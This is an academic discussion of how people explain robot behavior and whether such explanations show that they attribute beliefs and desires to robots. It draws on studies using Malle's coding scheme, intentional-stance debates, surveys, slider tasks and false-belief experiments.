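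Free answers can show what kind of belief people attribute to a robot, which a questionnaire that offered only "a belief" would not capture. Thellman and de Graaf had 155 people watch a video in which a man or woman tried to trick the robot Pepper by moving a ball from under one cup to another while Pepper looked away. To explain what Pepper did next, 19% of viewers credited it with a belief that the human was deceiving it. That belief is about someone else's mind and is much more demanding than a belief about where the ball is.

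The disadvantage of free answers is that somebody has to classify them. In Malle's coding manual, the test for a reason is whether the sentence still makes sense after adding "and that was her reason for choosing to". If a woman ignored an argument because she knew she was right, the explanation passes, since her certainty can be her reason for choosing to ignore it. Saying that she had a stomach ache because she ate too many cherries fails the test, since she did not choose the ache.

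Many answers are less clear, and coders classify them using the manual's conventions. When a driver explains speeding, they record "because I was in a hurry" as a desire but "because I was late" as a belief. "She was hungry" is a desire reason if it explains why Anne stole some peaches, but a causal history if it explains why she invited Ben to lunch. A small difference in how people talk about robots could therefore appear in the results as a difference in the mental states they attribute to them.

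The choice of scheme matters even more. Kopecka and Such used their own categories, and several of their examples would probably count differently under Malle's:

| Expected explanation | Kopecka and Such | Malle's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| "To keep the plant healthy" | Anthropomorphic (desire) | Desire reason |
| "The fridge was empty" | Anthropomorphic (perception) | Belief reason |
| "It saw creases in the fabric" | Anthropomorphic (perception) | Belief reason or causal history |
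| "It was a regular meal time" | Not anthropomorphic | Belief reason |
| "Because the user asked for recommendations" | Not anthropomorphic | Belief reason |
| "Because it's been programmed to separate lights and darks" | Not anthropomorphic | Causal history |

The manual's examples support this reading. It codes "it was his birthday" as an unmarked belief when that explains why a woman visited someone, and it codes "Cathy offered her the room" the same way when that explains why Anne moved in. A regular meal time and a user's request could likewise be a robot's reasons. All six explanations would then treat the robot's behavior as intentional, though Kopecka and Such class three of them as not anthropomorphic. Kopecka and Such's percentages therefore can't be compared directly with the share of reasons in a study that used Malle's scheme.

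A second person independently coded half of the explanations in Kopecka and Such's study, and the two coders agreed well (0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). This shows that they applied the categories consistently, but both could still have misunderstood what the participants meant.

That kind of misunderstanding is more likely with robots. Suppose someone says that a robot drove to its charger "because its battery was low". This is a belief reason if the speaker thinks the robot took the battery into account, but a cause if the speaker thinks a low battery simply triggers the movement. Coders are supposed to take the speaker's point of view, but they can rarely infer it from such a short answer. When the answer is about a hungry person, they can assume the speaker thinks the person noticed the hunger. When it is about a robot, they may rely on their own opinion of whether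 robots notice anything, and so find more or fewer mental states in the answers than the speakers had in mind. Researchers could hide from the coders which agent each answer was about, but coders could still identify the robot from any mention of batteries or programming.

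## Whether an explanation shows that people attribute a mind

In the title of their 2019 paper, de Graaf and Malle say that people's explanations of robot behavior "subtly reveal mental state inferences". This is a step from what people say to what they think, and it is easy to confuse three claims along the way:

- People use mental language about a robot.
- They attribute beliefs and desires to it.
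- They believe that it really has those beliefs and desires.

### A thermostat that "wants" the room warmer

Someone who says that a thermostat "wants" the room to be warmer is using mental language, but may mean only that the thermostat is set to 21 degrees and reads 18. If so, the speaker has not attributed a desire to it.

Attributing a desire to something seems to require at least reasoning with that desire. Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, imagine a person who predicts that a thermostat will turn up the heating in the morning because it wants to keep the room at 73 degrees Fahrenheit and knows that the temperature fell overnight. This person reasons with a belief and a desire, though anyone who knows what thermostats do could make the same prediction without them. But hardly anybody who talks this way believes that the thermostat really wants anything.

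People can also attribute a belief without using mental language, as when they explain an action by saying "the lift was broken". De Graaf and Malle found that people give reasons for what robots do, which is therefore evidence of attribution however the reasons are worded. Researchers disagree about what "attribute" means, and so about whether the finding is also evidence that people believe robots have mental states.

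### Whether attributing a belief means believing in it

*Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues, 2019) quotes Dennett's instructions for taking the intentional stance. You first decide to treat the object as a rational agent, then work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and finally predict that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. For example, a delivery robot at noon ought to believe that the main corridor is crowded and want its parcel to arrive on time, so it will probably go another way.

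The instructions include no question about whether the robot really has these beliefs and desires. Dennett wrote that it makes no difference to the calculation whether we call what we ascribe to computers beliefs or "Intentional whatnots".

Thellman and Ziemke build on this idea by distinguishing four questions: whether robots have minds, whether people think they do, which mental states people ascribe to robots, and whether ascribing them helps people predict what robots will do. When Donald Duck chases the chipmunks Chip and Dale for stealing his popcorn, we explain the chase by his anger, although we know he has no mental states. Thellman and Ziemke knew of no evidence that whether people think a robot's mental states are real affects how well they predict its behavior. On their account, de Graaf and Malle could find out which mental states people ascribe to robots without finding out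 whether people think robots have minds.

Edoardo Datteri of the University of Milano-Bicocca doubts that people can attribute a mental state to a robot without accepting that the state is real. Datteri argues that attributing a belief to a robot can't consist in saying that the robot has it, because people can attribute beliefs silently. It can't consist in outward behavior either, since someone may stand still while thinking that a robot wants to attack. Datteri concludes that attributing a mental state to a robot means believing that the robot has it. Although people can say something without meaning it literally, it is hard to see how they could believe something non-literally.

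On this definition, people who talk about a robot's desires without believing in them are not attributing desires at all. Datteri lists several views that they might hold instead. Applied to the thermostat, the list looks like this:

| View | What the speaker thinks when saying "it wants the room warmer" |
|---|---|
| Realism | The thermostat has a desire |
| Eliminativism | It has no desire |
| Reductionism | It has no desire, but it is in a physical or computational state that makes "warmer" the right word and "cooler" the wrong one |
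| Fictionalism | It has a desire in a story or a game of make-believe |
| Agnosticism | No belief either way |
| Instrumentalism | It is useful to assume a desire in order to predict what the thermostat will do |

Some of these views are compatible with each other. Datteri sets instrumentalism apart because it is a decision, like accepting a premise for the sake of argument, rather than a belief, and it can be combined with any of the other views.

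People who watch a Donald Duck cartoon believe that his anger exists only in the story, which is a view about whether it is real. The example therefore shows that people can explain behavior by mental states they consider unreal, but not that they can do so without taking any view on whether those states are real.

Thellman and Ziemke could reply that Datteri's conclusion follows from the definition. If attributing a belief means using it to explain or predict behavior, an instrumentalist attributes beliefs as much as a realist does. They could add that people usually explain what a robot does without thinking about whether its mental states are real, so there may be no view to discover. Datteri would answer that people can hold beliefs without being aware of them, and that someone who talks readily about a robot's desires probably has some beliefs about what lies behind its behavior. Datteri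 takes the lack of evidence that such views affect predictions as a reason to look for some.

This dispute is partly about what "attribution" means, but the meaning affects how much the explanations de Graaf and Malle collected can show. If attributing a mental state means using it in an explanation, then a reason explanation is an attribution. If it means believing that the robot has that mental state, the explanation is only a clue, because "it wanted to save time" may be shorthand for what the route-planning software minimises. Datteri accepts that such explanations are clues. The 2019 study was not designed to test whether people think robots' mental states are real, but Datteri considers its results relevant because people made the attributions spontaneously.

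### Asking people whether robots have minds

The two sides have since worked together, with Datteri and Ziemke both coauthoring *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?* (Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues, 2026). In this pilot study, 66 Swedish speakers answered a questionnaire by choosing the statement closest to their own view, first about today's robots and then about robots in principle, including future ones.

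| View | Today's robots | Robots in principle |
|---|---|---|
| They have (or can have) thoughts and intentions | 4.5% | 18.2% |
| I don't know | 24.2% | 30.3% |
| They lack (or cannot have) thoughts and intentions | 71.2% | 51.5% |

Participants then considered statements such as "Bacteria can think" and "Thinking requires a nervous system", and chose again for robots in principle. Sixty of the 66 kept their original view. The researchers tentatively take this stability as a sign that people believe these views rather than adopt them for convenience. However, the exercise was short, and people may also have wanted to seem consistent.

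We can't tell from the pilot study whether people who deny that today's robots have thoughts and intentions would still mention them when explaining a robot's behavior, because nobody in the study had to explain any. Their denial is therefore not enough to conclude that reason explanations of robots are only a manner of speaking. Thellman and Ziemke cite earlier evidence that people may deny a robot has a mind after describing its behavior as if it had one. They also describe an experiment in which people could say either that a robot "identified" the location of a box or that it "knew" the location, and most avoided the mental word, "knew".

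The answers also depend heavily on the question. Koban and Banks (2023), in *It feels, therefore it is*, reanalysed six studies in which 967 people met or watched a humanoid robot called Ray, which a hidden operator controlled. When asked whether Ray had "a mind", 53% said yes overall, with a range of 38% to 70% across the studies. This is far more than the 4.5% of Swedish participants who credited today's robots with thoughts and intentions. But Koban and Banks's participants had just seen a particular robot talk and act, and they had to answer yes or no, when some might have chosen "I don't know" if they could.

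Participants in the six studies also rated Ray's abilities on seven-point scales. They mostly agreed that it could do things like communicate and move by itself (average ratings of 4.6 to 5.5), and mostly disagreed that it could feel (2.6 to 3.7). But their ratings of feeling better predicted whether they said it had a mind. Each extra point for feeling raised the odds of a "yes" by 76%, compared with 40% for perceiving and acting. Ratings of its social and moral abilities made no reliable difference. Participants gave the ratings after the encounter, so those who had decided that Ray had a mind may have rated its feelings higher to match.

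Many people, then, seem to think of having a mind largely as being able to feel. Reason explanations require only beliefs and desires, so someone can sincerely think that a robot took the ramp because it believed the lift was broken, and still answer "no" when a researcher asks whether the robot has a mind.

### Choosing between mechanical and mental explanations

Marchesi and colleagues had people choose between explanations instead of asking them about minds. They showed 106 Italian speakers 34 scenes, each a sequence of three photographs of the humanoid robot iCub. Below each scene was a slider with a mechanical explanation at one end, such as one about calibration, and a mental explanation at the other, such as one about curiosity. Participants moved the slider towards the explanation they found more plausible, and the researchers converted its position to a score from 0 (completely mechanical)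 to 100 (completely mental).

The average score was 40.73, so people leaned slightly towards mechanical explanations. Averages for individual scenes ranged from 10.07 to 78.16. Among the 89 participants who were unfamiliar with robots, 69.7% averaged below 50 and 30.3% averaged above it.

The individual answers suggest that people do not divide into those who see a mind in the robot and those who see a machine, although these percentages make it look that way. The answers clustered towards the two ends of the scale, but people on the "mental" side averaged only 58.27, so they must have preferred mental explanations for some scenes and mechanical ones for others. Veit and Browning (2023), in *Social robots and the intentional stance*, likewise use Dennett's intentional and design stances to explain why people regard social robots as designed artefacts yet interact with them as if they were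 agents.

Other things in the photographs may have affected the choice. Marchesi and colleagues found no common factor that depended on the number of people in a scene. But their published averages work out at about 54 for the eleven scenes with one person and 35 for the 21 scenes that they list as having none. The two scenes with two people averaged only 29, so the choice may have depended mainly on what the robot seemed to be doing with the person.

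The slider measures which explanation people prefer when they must weigh the two against each other. It can't show whether they believed the mental explanation literally. It also makes people trade one explanation off against the other, although in Malle's theory the two can be compatible. There is also no human score to compare with the robot's. When Marchesi and colleagues tried the questionnaire with photographs of a person, participants found the task very strange, and the person seemed robotic to them.

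### Measures that do not rely on words

If people's words are ambiguous, their behavior may be better evidence of whether they attribute a mind. Thellman and Ziemke recommend false-belief tasks, in which an agent sees an object in one place and someone then moves it without the agent noticing. An observer who expects the agent to look in the old place is relying on what the agent believes rather than where the object is.

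Thellman and Ziemke (2020), in *Do You See what I See?*, tested this without asking about beliefs. In a video, a humanoid robot pointed to whichever of two baskets held a ball. Then someone drew a curtain in front of the robot and moved the ball to the other basket. The researchers recorded which of the robot's arms viewers glanced at before either arm moved. With an opaque curtain, 11 of 13 glances went to the arm on the side where the ball had been, as expected if viewers thought the robot had not seen the move. With a transparent curtain, only 4 of 10 did, so viewers seem to have been unsure whether the robot could see through it.

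Each group had 30 people, and most made no usable glance. Eye-movement tasks of this kind have also replicated poorly in research on how people understand each other. Even a reliable result would leave doubt about what the glances mean. Suppose someone holds a candle under a thermostat in a cold room. "It thinks the room is warm" correctly predicts that the heating will stay off, but so does "the sensor is picking up the candle". A viewer could similarly predict the robot's movement by thinking about what its camera had recorded.

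*An Implicit, Non-Verbal Measure of Belief Attribution to Robots* (2020) compares verbal and non-verbal measures. In its preliminary findings, the two did not always agree, and they diverged more when the robot's beliefs were harder to infer. One possible reason is that people rationalise when they have to put their thoughts into words.

The disagreement extends well beyond that comparison. *Mental State Attribution to Robots* (Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke, 2022) reviewed 155 empirical studies and found conflicts between what people reported and what their non-verbal behavior or brain activity suggested. It also found that people generally attribute mental states least to computers, more to robots and most to humans, though this pattern seemed to depend on whether the agent behaved socially. The tendency to attribute mental states to robots also varied with the person's age and motivation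 and with the robot's behavior, appearance and identity.

### Believing that a robot knows it is being tricked

The Pepper experiment connects attribution with how people treat a robot. Some viewers credited Pepper with the belief that a human was deceiving it. This is a second-order belief, meaning a belief about someone's mental states. The full report, *Does the Robot Know It Is Being Distracted?* (Thellman, Koenders and colleagues, 2024), explains that the researchers inferred this attribution from viewers' predictions. Of the 155 viewers, 19% expected Pepper to find the ball even though the person had moved it twice, which the researchers took to mean that these viewers thought Pepper had realized it was being tricked.

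That is a plausible reading, but some viewers may have thought Pepper could hear the cups move or had a sensor pointing the other way. Others may have guessed, since there were only two cups.

Participants then played a game in which they negotiated with a virtual version of the robot over how to divide resources. Thellman and de Graaf report that those who had predicted that Pepper would find the ball were less willing to accept unfair offers. Perhaps they thought the robot understood other people's intentions, and so took an unfair offer as a deliberate attempt to exploit them. However, these participants, about 29 people, were grouped by their own predictions rather than at random, so they may have been more suspicious than the rest, or readier to treat any opponent as a rival.

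When the researchers asked the same viewers about Pepper's ability to reason about other minds, they did not rate it any differently. Seeing Pepper find the ball changed what people said about the robot's reasoning, but not how they played the game. Researchers therefore needed both the ratings and the game to detect the attribution that went with rejecting unfair offers and the effect of seeing Pepper succeed.
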